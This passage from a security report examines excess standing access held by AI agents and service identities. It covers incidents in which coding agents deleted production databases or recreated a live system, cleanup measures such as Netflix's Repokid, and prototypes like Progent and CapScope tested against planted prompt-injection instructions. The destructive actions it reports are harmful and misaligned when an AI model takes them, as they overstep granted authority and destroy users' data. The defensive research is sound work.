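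Railway's main change was to delay deletions. Its dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, and its API now does the same. Railway also delays the deletion of backups and has promised to reconsider how customers choose a token's scope. The delay lowers L, the loss from misuse in the earlier calculation, but a token like PocketOS's still carries the same permissions. The delay also doesn't help if an agent discloses data.

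### Access borrowed from an employee

In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, caused a 13-hour outage at the company's cloud division, AWS, when it decided to "delete and recreate" a system, according to the Financial Times account summarized in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Amazon says the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and that no customers contacted it about the disruption.

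Kiro was working with an engineer's access. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" (*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*). It hasn't explained who granted those permissions, when, or why. Amazon calls the role misconfigured, which could mean that someone set it up badly from the start or that its permissions had grown over several years. The engineer's colleagues might not have noticed either problem until the agent used the extra access.

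Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorization by default before it acts. But Amazon didn't explain in its published reply whether the engineer approved the deletion or had turned the prompts off. According to The Stack, a senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervening, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Afterward, Amazon added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access, which suggests it saw the lack of a second check as part of the problem, not just one faulty role.

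Amazon's leaders had set a goal for 80% of developers to use AI tools every week, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. A goal like this means agents use engineers' access more often, so any permissions the engineers don't need matter more. There is no evidence that the goal affected this engineer's decision.

An employee of Vercel, a web hosting company, signed up for an office tool with AI agents that could act in other applications. The tool's maker, Context, says in its *Security Update* (2026) that the employee used a Vercel work account and chose "Allow All", and that Vercel's settings appear to have let an employee grant such broad access. Agarwal (2026) explains in *What the Vercel / Context.ai Incident Means for You* that "Allow All" granted every Google Workspace permission the tool had requested.

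In March 2026, an intruder in Context's systems probably stole the tokens that held this access. According to Vercel (2026), the intruder took over the employee's Google account, then their Vercel account, and eventually read settings where some customers had stored keys and passwords. Context had released the tool only in June 2025, so the grant was less than ten months old. Neither company says which of the permissions the employee's work required, or whether the employee still used the tool.

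The employee let a tool act in a work account, which left the tool's maker holding tokens that a thief could use. No agent made a bad decision. Vercel wasn't a customer of Context, so its security team may not have known the connection existed.

Context had already shut the tool down when it learned about the incident at Vercel. Vercel closed the incident on October 16, 2026. The product changes it lists include stronger defaults for customers' stored settings and a clearer activity log. These protect data that an intruder might reach through an employee's account, but they don't limit the access an employee can grant to an outside tool. Vercel may have changed that separately.

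### A token that outlived the contract

Drift is a website chatbot owned by the sales software company Salesloft. Many customers connected it to Salesforce, where they keep records of their own customers. For this connection, Drift held a token for each customer's Salesforce account. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an intruder used stolen tokens to copy data from many of these accounts between August 8 and 18, 2025. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on August 20.

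SpyCloud, which sells protection against identity theft, was among the companies affected. It was no longer a Drift customer, according to its *Salesloft Drift Incident*, but Drift's token for its Salesforce account still worked, even though the token no longer needed any of its permissions. SpyCloud ended the token's access after learning of the theft.

Of the five cases, this is the clearest example of access that nobody removed. Access can become excessive without anyone adding a permission if the need for it ends and the grant stays in place. SpyCloud doesn't say how long the token had gone unused or who was responsible for it. When a company cancels a chatbot, there may be nothing to prompt the Salesforce administrator to revoke its access.

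It is harder to judge whether current customers had granted excessive access. Cloudflare (2025), which runs internet infrastructure, used Drift to let visitors to its website contact the company. The stolen credential let the intruder read the text of Cloudflare's support cases, where the company found 104 of its own access tokens. A chatbot that passes messages to staff might need to create a support case, but it seems unlikely to need to read every old one. Cloudflare doesn't list the permissions it had granted or say which ones Drift needed, though it advises other companies to give such tools only the access they need.

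Okta was also a target but blocked the attempt because the request using the stolen token came from an unrecognized network address, according to Xcitium's *Salesloft-Drift Data Breach*. The address restriction didn't narrow the token's access, but it made the token much less useful to anyone except Drift.

After the theft, Cloudflare disconnected every outside tool from Salesforce, reconnected them under stricter controls, and began replacing their credentials weekly. The intruder first entered Cloudflare's account on August 12 and copied the support cases about four and a half days later. If Cloudflare had already been replacing credentials weekly, a replacement would have had roughly a 65% chance of falling between those two events, assuming random timing. The replacement wouldn't have helped if the intruder could still reach Drift's systems and take the new token.

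Salesloft replaced its credentials, reduced privileges to the minimum each function needed, and shortened sessions on its internal systems, according to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*. It also stopped using personal access tokens to reach its code on GitHub, because the intruder had used some of them earlier in the year. These are the broadest reductions in access any of the companies described, but Salesloft doesn't say how many permissions it removed.

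### Blaming the AI or the access

Amazon insists that "user error", not AI, caused its disruption. According to The Decoder, Amazon told Reuters that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Gizmodo replied that an AI agent did make the mistake, even if a person could have made it too.

Both points are true. The disruption required both an operator that chose to delete the system and a role that allowed it, so either a more careful operator or a narrower role would have prevented it. Amazon's explanation is a good reason to fix the role, but it doesn't rule out that Kiro was more likely than an engineer to make the mistake.

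Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. A single incident can't show whether they are, but Amazon could test this by comparing how often production changes made by agents and similar changes made by people cause disruptions. If agents made 10% of the changes and caused 30% of the disruptions, a change by an agent would be nearly four times as likely to cause a disruption as a change by a person.

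The two sides also disagree about how many incidents there were. The Financial Times reported at least two outages involving AI tools. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", but The Decoder reports that Amazon also said the second incident didn't affect a "customer facing AWS service". Amazon may therefore be disputing what the second incident affected rather than whether it happened.

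In the PocketOS case, Crane blames Cursor for failing to stop the agent and Railway for the token and the backups. He says much less about his own company's decision to keep a powerful token in a file that an agent could read. Abdelwahab acknowledges that the token was broad but emphasizes that nobody had told the agent to delete a database.

Crane emphasizes the agent's "confession", a message in which it listed the rules it had broken. The message is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model can write a plausible explanation for an action without access to the real cause. But Crane says the rules the agent quoted match Cursor's documentation and PocketOS's own project rules, so the agent probably had instructions not to take destructive actions.

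Lemkin had given Replit's agent clear instructions too. In both cases the instructions failed, and an account without permission to delete live data would have prevented the loss. This favors narrowing access first, even if the agent's decision was indefensible, because a company can check that a permission is gone but not that an agent will never make a bad choice.

Narrowing access helps less when the agent needs the dangerous permission to do its job. In October 2026, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware) described an agent with access to a production server. If the agent's job was to change files there, it may have needed the same permission that allowed the deletion. Better supervision or a separate backup would then have been more useful than narrower access.

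How people describe an incident also affects what researchers can learn from it. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public register, attributes the deletion to an agent that misinterpreted a routine task. Its summary doesn't mention the broadly scoped token that the AI Incident Database mentions. A researcher who searched both registers for incidents involving excess access could therefore miss this one in the OECD's.

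### How the access became excessive

| Case | Access involved | How it became excessive | Main change afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | The agent's own access to a shared database | Too broad from the start | The agent can't modify the live database |
| PocketOS | A token stored for another job | Too broad from the start | Railway delays deletions by 48 hours |
| Vercel | An employee's work account | Probably too broad from the start | Stronger defaults for stored settings |
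| Kiro | An engineer's role | Unknown | Peer review for production access |
| Drift at SpyCloud | A former supplier's token | Nobody removed it when the contract ended | SpyCloud ended the token's access |
| Drift at Cloudflare | A current supplier's token | Excess likely but not documented | Stricter controls and weekly replacement |

Kiro and the tool at Vercel both acted through a person's access, so their permissions depended on what that person could do or agree to. PocketOS's agent also used access that wasn't its own, but it did so through a stored token that nobody had meant to give it. That token would not have appeared in a list of the agent's own permissions.

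Three of the cases support the prediction that defaults largely determine how much access agents get. Replit's customers got a shared database by default, PocketOS got its token the easiest way, and the Vercel employee accepted every permission on a consent screen. None of them had to make an unusual request to get broad access.

None of the cases clearly shows permission creep, the gradual addition of permissions. This is only weak evidence that creep is rare, because no company published a history of the permissions it had granted earlier, and Amazon's engineer could have acquired the extra permissions gradually.

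### Excess access that causes no incident

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from the data security vendor Cyera, collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Even a perfect collection couldn't show how often excess access leads to harm, because incident reports leave out agents that have unnecessary permissions but never misuse them. The same 188 cases would mean a much higher risk per agent if 1,000 agents had too much access than if 10 million did.

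For the same reason, counting the incidents that involved an agent with excess access doesn't show whether the excess mattered. If 70% of all agents had too much access, about 70% of incidents would involve such agents even if the excess made no difference. A case is more informative when it identifies the permission that allowed the damage. At PocketOS, that was permission to delete volumes, which the token didn't need for changing domain names, so the excess clearly mattered.

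Which incidents become public also depends on who wants to discuss them. A company that quietly restores a deleted database has little reason to explain what access its agent had. Crane published his account while he was angry with two suppliers and had already contacted lawyers. Amazon replied publicly after a newspaper report based partly on employees' accounts. In September 2025, CyberScoop noted that Salesloft was still withholding important details, including how the intruder had got into its GitHub account.

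Better recovery could make excess access even harder to see. If an agent deletes another volume at Railway and the volume's owner restores it within 48 hours, the mistake may take only a few minutes to fix. The owner will probably not publish a statement and may not replace the token.

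## Measures that have reduced standing access in deployed systems

After an incident, a company usually describes its fix without saying how much access it removed. Companies that try to cut access before anything goes wrong often leave out the same figure. Some measures have clearly reduced access in working systems, but the most convincing numbers come from employees' accounts and phone apps, not from agents. Four questions help to judge the evidence:

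- Did the measure apply to non-human identities, such as applications, build pipelines or agents?
- Did anyone measure access itself before and after, and not just count alerts or finished reviews?
- Was there a comparison group to show what would have happened anyway?
- Did the reduction last?

### Automatic removal at Netflix

Netflix runs its applications on AWS and wrote a program, Repokid, that removes the permissions they don't use. The clearest description is in Farrow (2018), in *Interview with Travis McPeak*, a conversation with one of Repokid's main developers. Netflix's *Repokid*, the program's manual, adds the default settings. The process has six steps:

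1. When a developer creates an application, Netflix's deployment tool gives it a role of its own with a standard set of permissions. Unusual or dangerous permissions require a manual review.
2. A companion program, Aardvark, collects AWS's records of which services each role has used.
3. Repokid works out which permissions each role could lose. By default it skips roles less than 90 days old, and the security team can exempt roles that do something important but rare.
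4. The security team can schedule the cut, by default seven days ahead. Netflix warns developers and lets them opt out.
5. Repokid rewrites the role's policy without the unused permissions and saves the old version.
6. If the application breaks, the security team restores the earlier version.

Bengtson and McPeak, in *Reducing Risk of Credential Compromise @Netflix*, say the standard set of permissions covers 90% to 95% of cases and deliberately includes more than most applications need. Netflix grants the extra permissions on the first day because it expects to remove them later. An application that nobody uses eventually loses all its permissions, so the same method could remove permissions from the idle agent roles that Tenable found on AWS.

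Repokid also spares teams from doing cleanups themselves, which they had no reason to spend time on. They now need to act only if they object. Netflix's security team used to review requests for more access at length, but came to settle them in a quick conversation because Repokid would later remove any permission the developer didn't use.

*Least Privilege* (McPeak, 2018) says Netflix automatically removed unused permissions across its environment. Neither McPeak nor Bengtson says how many permissions Netflix removed or what share of the removals broke something. Netflix could probably have calculated the number removed, because Repokid counts each role's permissions whenever it removes some and can export the totals.

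The evidence on breakage is anecdotal. McPeak admitted that Netflix had inconvenienced some developers. Bengtson said that a refused request was a poor sign of an attack, partly because Repokid might have removed a permission that the application seldom used. His remark suggests that such removals happened occasionally, but it doesn't show how often they stopped important work.

Repokid can leave a role with permissions it doesn't need, so McPeak went too far in telling Farrow that the method eventually produces "perfect least-privilege policies". McPeak's reason was that an application must have used every permission that remains, but an application can use a permission it doesn't need. Also, according to Policy Sentry's *Comparison to other tools*, the AWS records behind Repokid show which services a role used but not which operations. If a role can perform all 106 operations of the S3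 storage service and only reads one file, Repokid would have to keep all 106 if it had only those records. It also edits only inline policies, which belong to a single role, so it doesn't remove permissions that come from a policy shared among several roles.

Policies based on more detailed logs can instead grant too little access. McPeak warned in Security Boulevard's *Least Privilege, Automated and Gift Wrapped for You* (2021) that AWS's activity log still left out many operations, so a policy built from it could lack permissions an application needed. He was advising a company that sold an alternative, but Netflix's use of both sources suggests neither was enough alone.

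Netflix found that relatively few applications needed an exemption for rare tasks. Agents may need many more, and each exemption leaves standing access in place.

It is also unclear how long Netflix continued this. The public version of Repokid was last updated in July 2023, according to *Repokid*, its entry in the Ecosyste.ms index of open-source software. Netflix may have continued with an internal version or moved to something else.

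### Counting permissions at Motive

Motive, which makes software for vehicle fleets, did publish counts. Moolrajani (2023), in *Identifying & Reducing Permission Explosion in AWS*, shows what happened to a role that the company's testing staff shared:

| Step | Permissions left |
|---|---|
| Start | 763 |
| Remove permissions for types of resource that nobody used | 618 |
| Remove other permissions that nobody used | 476 |
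| Remove permissions that people rarely used | 286 |

The role lost 62.5% of its permissions. But the last step removed 190 permissions that somebody had used at least once. Moolrajani scored each permission by how often people used it and how many of them did:

score = (median days used ÷ total days) × (people who used it ÷ people in the role)

Motive's policy generator ran every week on 90 days of data and removed permissions that scored below about 0.1. A permission that only one person in a 25-person role used, even every day, would score 1 × 1/25, or 0.04, and be removed. The formula therefore works badly when people with different jobs share a role.

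Motive split such roles. It had grown from 50 engineers who worked on everything to 500 who worked on specific areas, but teams kept using the old roles. One administrator role gave 29 people 75 permissions each. After Motive moved some of them to narrower roles, such as one with 18 permissions for database administrators, the average fell to 32 per person. A company whose agents share one service account could do the same, and would probably have to remove fewer permissions that are in use.

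These counts are better evidence than Netflix's description, but they cover only a few roles that Moolrajani chose as examples, and people, not software, used those roles. He doesn't report how many people lost access they needed or how many permissions the roles held a year later.

### Tools from AWS, Google and Microsoft

Cloud providers now sell or include tools that find unused access, so a company no longer has to run a tool like Repokid itself. AWS's *Least Privilege Review* recommends IAM Access Analyzer, along with periodic reviews of roles. According to Private DevOps, a technical blog, the customer sets the number of days, from 1 to 365, after which idle access counts as unused, and pays a monthly charge for each role and user the tool analyzes. Google Cloud's recommender normally analyzes 90 days of use and also tries to predict which unused permissions an account will need later.

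The reporting agent in the earlier example would keep its January archiving permission with AWS's tool only if the team chose a long enough period, and with Google's only if the tool correctly predicted the need.

Neither tool reduces access until someone acts on its findings. A company that acts on 50 of 5,000 findings has better information but has barely reduced access. The number of customers who turn on a tool is therefore poor evidence that access has been reduced.

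Microsoft has reported removals from its own systems under its Secure Future Initiative, a security program it began in 2023. In September 2024, Microsoft said it had eliminated 730,000 unused apps. In July 2025, it said more than 200 engineers had dealt with over 1,000 cases in which applications had high-privilege access in Microsoft 365. The second figure is more relevant to agents because it concerns software that could reach customers' content without showing that it was acting for a particular user. Both figures count removals, so without the number of apps and high-privilege cases that remained, readers can't tell what share of the excess Microsoft removed or whether its teams were adding new cases at the same time.

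### GitHub's read-only default

A safer default reduces access without anyone having to review old permissions, but usually only for new accounts. The effect is hard to measure, as GitHub's experience shows. A GitHub workflow is a file of automated steps that test, build or publish a project's code, and GitHub gives each run a temporary token. In April 2021, GitHub let developers limit that token's permissions but kept read and write access to everything as the default (GitHub, 2021).

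In *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows*, Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues (2022) examined 447,238 workflows from repositories active up to July 2021. They reported that 99.8% were over-privileged, but this is the share that did not set permissions at all. Only about 900 workflow files, or 0.2%, set them, and 62% of those chose read-only access.

Some of those workflows needed write access. Koishybayev and colleagues found repositories by looking for activity from GitHub's own automation account, so their sample favored workflows that had changed something on GitHub. An administrator could also set read-only access for a whole repository or organization, which the workflow files wouldn't show. The 99.8% therefore overestimates excess access. It is much better evidence that people keep defaults, although the alternative to the default had existed for only about three months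 when the data ended.

GitHub (2023) announced in February that new organizations and new personal repositories would start with a read-only token. Existing ones kept their settings, and anyone could switch back. New repositories inside an organization inherit its setting, so a company that joined GitHub in 2019 could still be creating repositories whose tokens have write access unless an administrator has changed the setting.

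Two later reports suggest that much of the excess remained in the first few months. GitHub (2023) said in June that default settings still gave a significant number of workflows full write access they did not need. In August, Palo Alto Networks' *Third-Party GitHub Actions* (2023) argued that the world's most popular repositories were failing to manage these permissions. Neither report measured the effect of the new default.

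The newest over-privilege figure, 46.3%, is lower than the earlier 99.8% because it uses a different definition. For their updated paper *Granite*, Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu (2025) collected workflows from popular repositories in October 2026 and found that 46.3% of 12,915 jobs were over-privileged. (A job is a group of steps within a workflow that share one token.) They estimated the permissions that each job's steps needed between them, then counted the job as over-privileged if any single step didn't need them all.

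Suppose one step in a GitHub job lists the files in a proposed change and the next posts a comment on it. Only the second needs write permission, but both get it. Moazen and colleagues would count this job as over-privileged even if the project's owner had chosen the narrowest permissions GitHub allows for it. Among the jobs for which they had data on more than one step, 97% were over-privileged by this standard.

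Their definition also counts some harmless excess. When they ran 39 of the jobs, 38 had a step with a permission it didn't use. After they left out three kinds of read access that anyone has to a public repository, the number fell to 14.

GitHub could measure the effect of its new default by comparing organizations created just before and just after the change. The useful figures would be the share of organizations whose workflows have write access they don't need, and the share of newer organizations that switched back to the old setting.

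### Google Cloud's default accounts

Google Cloud used to give each project's default service accounts a role that could edit nearly everything in the project. A customer can turn on a policy that stops this, and Google made that policy the default for organizations created from May 2024. Datadog found that the share of virtual machines with sensitive permissions through a default service account fell from 37% in 2023 to 33% in September 2024.

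Google's change probably explains little of that fall. The change was four months old and applied only to new organizations, which can't have owned many of the machines yet. Datadog also saw fewer machines with excessive access on AWS over the same year, so customers of both platforms may have become more careful.

New defaults spread slowly because they do little for old machines that nobody replaces. For example, AWS has a safer way for a virtual machine to get its credentials, which blocks a common method of stealing them. Before 2024, AWS had begun to require it by default in some of its machine images, and in March 2024 it let customers require it for all new machines in a region. By September, 42% of running machines launched in the previous two weeks required it, compared with 10% of those more than a year old. Greater awareness also explains part of the gap.

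Old machines often keep a loose setting even when tightening it would break nothing. Datadog found that 70% of machines had used only the safer method for two weeks, while 32% required it. The other 38% could apparently have required it without disruption. To benefit quickly from a better default, a company therefore has to apply it to existing accounts too, after checking which ones still depend on the old setting.

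### Warnings to app developers

Google has also tried telling developers when their apps ask for too much. *Reducing Permission Requests in Mobile Apps* (Peddinti et al., 2019) describes a warning that Google Play, the Android app store, shows developers when their app requests a permission that very few similar apps request. For example, a flashlight app that requests a user's contacts would stand out because most flashlight apps don't request them.

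Of the apps that received a warning, 59% dropped permissions. Some would have done so anyway, so the warning changed at most 59% of them. Even half that would be impressive for a nonbinding warning.

The method needs no record of which permissions an app used, and one developer's correction protects everyone who installs the new version. A marketplace for agent skills or MCP servers could copy it, but the warning only compares an app with its competitors, so it would find less excess if most makers of similar tools asked for too much. Removing a permission from a tool but not from the account behind it may also leave the agent another way to use that permission.

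### Credentials that expire

The clearest trend in recent cloud data concerns how long credentials last. With keyless authentication, a pipeline doesn't store a permanent key. Each time it runs, GitHub vouches for its identity, the cloud provider checks this against the role's rules, and the pipeline gets a credential that expires soon afterward. Among organizations that use GitHub's pipelines with AWS, Datadog found that the share using only this method rose from 37% in 2024 to 45% in 2025 and 54% in 2026. Other platforms are far behind:

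| Cloud platform, 2026 | Only keyless | Both methods | Only long-lived keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 54% | 22% | 24% |
| Google Cloud | 22% | 13% | 65% |
| Azure | 5% | 52% | 43% |

Datadog identified the method from successful sign-ins, so the 54% can include organizations that stopped using an old key without deleting it. Anyone with a copy of that key could still sign in. The figures also come from Datadog's customers, whose mix may have changed between years, but a rise of 17 points in two years is probably too large to be explained by that alone.

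Keyless authentication shortens a credential's life but doesn't change the role's permissions. For a role with 40 permissions, using a one-hour credential once a day cuts the daily total from 960 permission-hours to 40, as in the earlier table. But if the pipeline needs only two of the permissions, 38 of the 40 permission-hours are still excess. Datadog notes that pipelines usually hold broad permissions to deploy software, and its figures on keyless pipelines don't show whether those roles became narrower.

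An hour is also long enough for an attack. The token that GitHub gives a workflow stops working when the job ends, but Moazen and colleagues describe malicious software packages that took such tokens during a job in 2026 and used their write permission to publish stolen secrets in the victims' repositories. An attacker who controls the pipeline can also wait for the next run and get a new credential.

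Restricting where a credential works can further limit how a thief can use it. Netflix locked some of its applications' temporary credentials to its own network. When an outside researcher tricked one application into handing over its credentials, AWS refused the researcher's requests even though the role allowed those actions. This is one case, but it tested the restriction against an actual theft. The restriction wouldn't have stopped the application, or an agent running inside the network, from misusing the same permissions.

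The share of Azure application accounts with a key more than three years old fell from about 17% in 2024 to 13% in 2026, while the share rose on AWS and Google Cloud. A likely reason is that Azure's web portal limits new keys to two years, which forces customers to replace them. A general trend toward better habits is a less likely explanation because it would probably have lowered the share on the other two platforms too, though they offer only a rough comparison.

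Replacing an account's key locks out a thief who copied the old one, but the account can keep the same permissions around the clock. Among Azure application accounts with active keys, 66% had one created in the past year, and only 5% of organizations used no long-lived keys in their GitHub pipelines. Azure customers seem mostly to be replacing old keys with new ones.

### Just-in-time access

Just-in-time access goes further than a short-lived credential because it also removes the permissions between tasks. PwC's *From over-privileged to Just-in-Time* (2026) describes a design for pipelines on AWS. When a developer starts a deployment, an automated workflow creates a role and a temporary credential for it. The pipeline uses them to deploy the software, and another program then deletes the role.

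The description from PwC, a consulting firm, shows how the design works but does not show how much access any particular company removed by adopting it. Each role gets its permissions from a predefined set for a type of job, such as billing or security. If that set is too broad, every new role based on it will also have too much access, though for less time.

The system that grants access also needs powerful permissions at all times. Repokid has the same weakness. According to its manual, it needs a role in every AWS account that can rewrite or delete any other role's policies. Anyone who took over that role could give themselves almost any access in the account. A company that adopts either approach replaces excess access in many places with very broad access in one, which is probably an improvement if it guards that identity closely.

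Just-in-time access also does little if the system approves every request, because an agent that can get administrator rights in two seconds is nearly as dangerous as one that always has them. The delay and the record of each request may help investigators, but only a rule or a reviewer that sometimes refuses requests will prevent misuse. To show that the method works in production, a company would have to publish how many permission-hours its agents held before and after adopting it, and how many requests it refused.

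### Access reviews

In a periodic access review, a manager or system owner confirms which permissions each account should keep. The best result is the 30% to 50% cut at the investment bank described earlier. But that review relied on employees to give up permissions they didn't use, and an agent can't be relied on to identify which permissions its owner would want it to keep.

Reviewers can also approve everything without reading it, and the review still counts as complete. A manager who has an hour to check 500 permissions has about seven seconds for each. Approving a permission takes one click, while removing it risks a complaint. Unlike approving a single prompt, carelessly approving a permission in a review can leave access in place until the next review.

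A completion rate of 100% therefore doesn't show that access fell. A company should record how many permissions reviewers removed and how many of those it later had to restore. It could also add harmless test permissions that no account needs and count how many reviewers catch, much as Anthropic swapped dangerous commands into approval prompts in its study. If reviewers miss most of them, reviewing monthly instead of yearly will take more of their time without removing much more access.

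Ending access unless someone renews it may reduce excess access more than adding reviews would, because unneeded access no longer continues just because a busy or absent reviewer fails to object. However, it can also remove access needed for a yearly archive if the owner is on vacation when renewal is due. Repokid avoids some of this risk by removing only permissions with no logged use, warning the owner first and making the change quick to undo.

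### How strong the evidence is

None of these measures passes all four tests. The table ranks them by how well the published figures show that access fell:

| Measure | Non-human identities | Access before and after | Comparison group | Lasting effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings on Google Play | Apps, not agents | 59% of warned apps dropped permissions | None in that figure | Unclear |
| Removal of little-used permissions at Motive | No, staff roles | 763 permissions cut to 286 in one role | None | Unclear |
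| Access review at an investment bank | No, employees | 30% to 50% fewer active permissions for most | None | Unclear |
| Google Cloud's narrower default | Yes | Machines with sensitive permissions fell from 37% to 33% | AWS improved too, so the cause is uncertain | One year of data |
| Limits on the age of Azure keys | Yes | Only key age: old keys fell from 17% to 13% | Keys on AWS and Google Cloud got older | Two years so far |
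| Keyless pipelines on AWS | Yes | Only credential type: 37% to 54% | None | Two years so far |
| Microsoft's removal of apps and broad access | Yes | Removals only, without totals | None | Unclear |
| Automatic removal at Netflix | Yes | Unpublished | None | Unclear |
| GitHub's read-only default | Yes | No comparable figures | None | Still covers only new organizations and personal repositories |
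| Just-in-time roles for pipelines | Yes | A design, not a measurement | None | Unknown |

Netflix's method is probably more effective than its place in the table suggests, because removing a permission narrows what a role can do, while giving the role a shorter-lived credential doesn't. The available evidence doesn't show how much access Netflix removed or what the drawbacks were.

Another company could supply that evidence with fairly little effort. If it had 400 agent roles, it could start automatic removal on a random 200 and leave the rest alone for six months. It would then compare how many permissions each group held, how many tasks had failed for lack of access, and how many permissions it had restored. Counting the first group's permissions again a year later would show whether their access had grown back.

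## Prototypes of task-scoped access for agents

Most measures that companies already use reduce access after someone has granted it. Researchers have built prototypes that instead work out which permissions a task requires, allow only those, and withdraw them afterward. In tests, these limits stopped most attacks that relied on planted instructions, but they sometimes withheld access a task needed. Many teams grant too much access to avoid that problem.

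### One task from request to withdrawal

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the actions in an email from Alice with the subject "TODOs for the week". The prototypes differ, but a complete system would take five steps:

1. It reads the user's request before the agent opens any email, because an attacker could have written an email but not the request.
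2. A language model derives the permissions. So far it can tell only that the agent must search for an email with that sender and subject.
3. A credential service issues a token that covers this search and soon expires.
4. The email turns out to ask for a summary of the user's recent emails, posted on the messaging service Slack. The agent therefore requests permission to read those emails and post the message.
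5. The system withdraws each permission once the agent no longer needs it.

The second step may not have a single right answer. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Google often lists several scopes for one operation and leaves the choice to the developer. Suppose one scope lets an agent read all of a user's files and another lets it read and edit a single folder. Either is enough to summarize a file in that folder, but each allows something the other doesn't, so someone has to decide which is riskier.

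Services can already perform the third step in some cases. Parkinson and colleagues point out that GitHub, for example, can issue an app a one-hour token limited to named repositories and permissions. Many prototypes skip this step and instead check the agent's actions, leaving its tools with their existing tokens.

The fourth step is difficult because a real need and a planted instruction can arrive in the same email. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes treating the user's task as the authorization and asking the user only about actions that fall outside it. A request to pay one bill would authorize that payment. With ordinary scopes, a bank can only ask whether the agent may make transfers. After a refusal, the prototype in *AC4A* (2026) shows the user which permission is missing. That should reduce the guessing that led administrators to make insecure fixes in the logging experiment.

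*CreepScope* (2026) points out that checking every action doesn't ensure that access ends after use. *Lingering Authority* (2026) addresses this for coding agents by tying permissions to the task and its current phase. An agent can still keep access after a user removes a permission if another permission overlaps with it. In *AC4A*, for example, a user who removes one calendar permission may leave another that covers the same month.

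### Predicting permissions from the task description

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, September 2026) tested how well software can determine which permissions an agent needs for a task. It used 600 invented tasks from six departments of a fictional company and a list of 15 permissions, such as reading a database or sending external email. The system granted a permission only if the department's role included it, a model predicted from the task description that the task required it, and granting it wouldn't complete a forbidden combination of permissions.

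Noyan trained RoBERTa-large, a small language model, on 500 of the tasks and compared it with Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model that saw six examples. These are the results for the models alone on the other 100 tasks:

| Model | Tasks missing a needed permission | Tasks given an excess permission |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 21% | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11% | 42% |

For both models, more dangerous permissions had higher confidence thresholds. When Noyan loosened these thresholds for RoBERTa-large, the share of tasks missing a permission they needed fell to 16%, but 41% then got one they didn't need. With a strict threshold for every permission, 27% of tasks were missing one they needed. No setting met both conditions Noyan had set for deployment before the test, which were fewer than 10% of tasks missing a permission and at least 90% precision (roughly, nine in ten grants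 correct).

The combined system removed 84.4% of the agent's access, weighted by risk, while department roles alone removed 27.9%. Both figures are inflated because they are measured against an agent with all 15 permissions for every task. The combined system still removed 78% of the access that department roles left in place. But the measure also counts the removal of permissions the task needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%.

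No agent carried out the tasks, so the effect on completion is an estimate. The combined system failed to grant some of the access needed for 23% of tasks, so about 77% could have gone ahead without another grant. All the tasks were legitimate, so the test didn't measure how the model would respond to a description that an attacker had altered.

Establishing the correct permissions for each task also took some work. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), which introduced the dataset, reports that a language model's lists of permissions exactly matched a human expert's for 68% of 60 tasks. The figure was 85% after a review, which found that half of the disagreements were human errors.

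### Checking every tool call

Progent limits what an agent can do with its tools without changing the accounts those tools use. A language model writes rules about which tools the agent may call and with what arguments, and ordinary code checks each call against the rules. In the email example, the first rule allows only a search for Alice's message.

The model can propose new rules as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions, then checks whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones blocked. If not, the new rules take effect automatically. For example, when the agent learns the user's Slack name, Progent can restrict messages to that name without asking anyone. Any expansion of access requires approval, so if a planted instruction tells the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger, the approver can refuse.

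Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, messaging and office tasks with planted instructions. With GPT-4o as the agent, the attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defense and 1.0% with Progent, even though the test approved every expansion automatically. Most of the reduction came from the initial rules, since keeping them fixed for the whole task cut the rate to 2.5%. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. On both benchmarks, agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it.

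Shi and colleagues didn't report how often the rules withheld a needed permission or allowed an excess one, so their results aren't directly comparable with Noyan's. They also let agents use nonsensitive read-only tools in every AgentDojo task. The results are therefore good evidence that Progent blocks harmful actions and weaker evidence that it limits an agent to the access it needs.

No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the rules, but Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, which suggests that real reviewers would do worse. Only 6% of rule updates were expansions, but if a task involved ten updates and each had a 6% chance of needing approval, a reviewer would be interrupted at least once in 46% of tasks.

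A second prototype, CapScope, fixes the limits before the agent reads any files. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, tested it on five small Python repairs, each of which involved several agents. A model predicts the necessary permissions from the user's request and the names of the project's files. Each agent then gets only its own share, so the agent that runs the tests can't edit the code. The researchers planted instructions to take a harmful action and ran each setup 75 times:

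| Limits on the agents | Repairs completed | Runs in which the planted action happened | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 47 | 145 seconds |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 70 | 46 | 140 seconds |
| One set of permissions per task | 68 | 33 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope: separate permissions per agent | 68 | 3 | 316 seconds |

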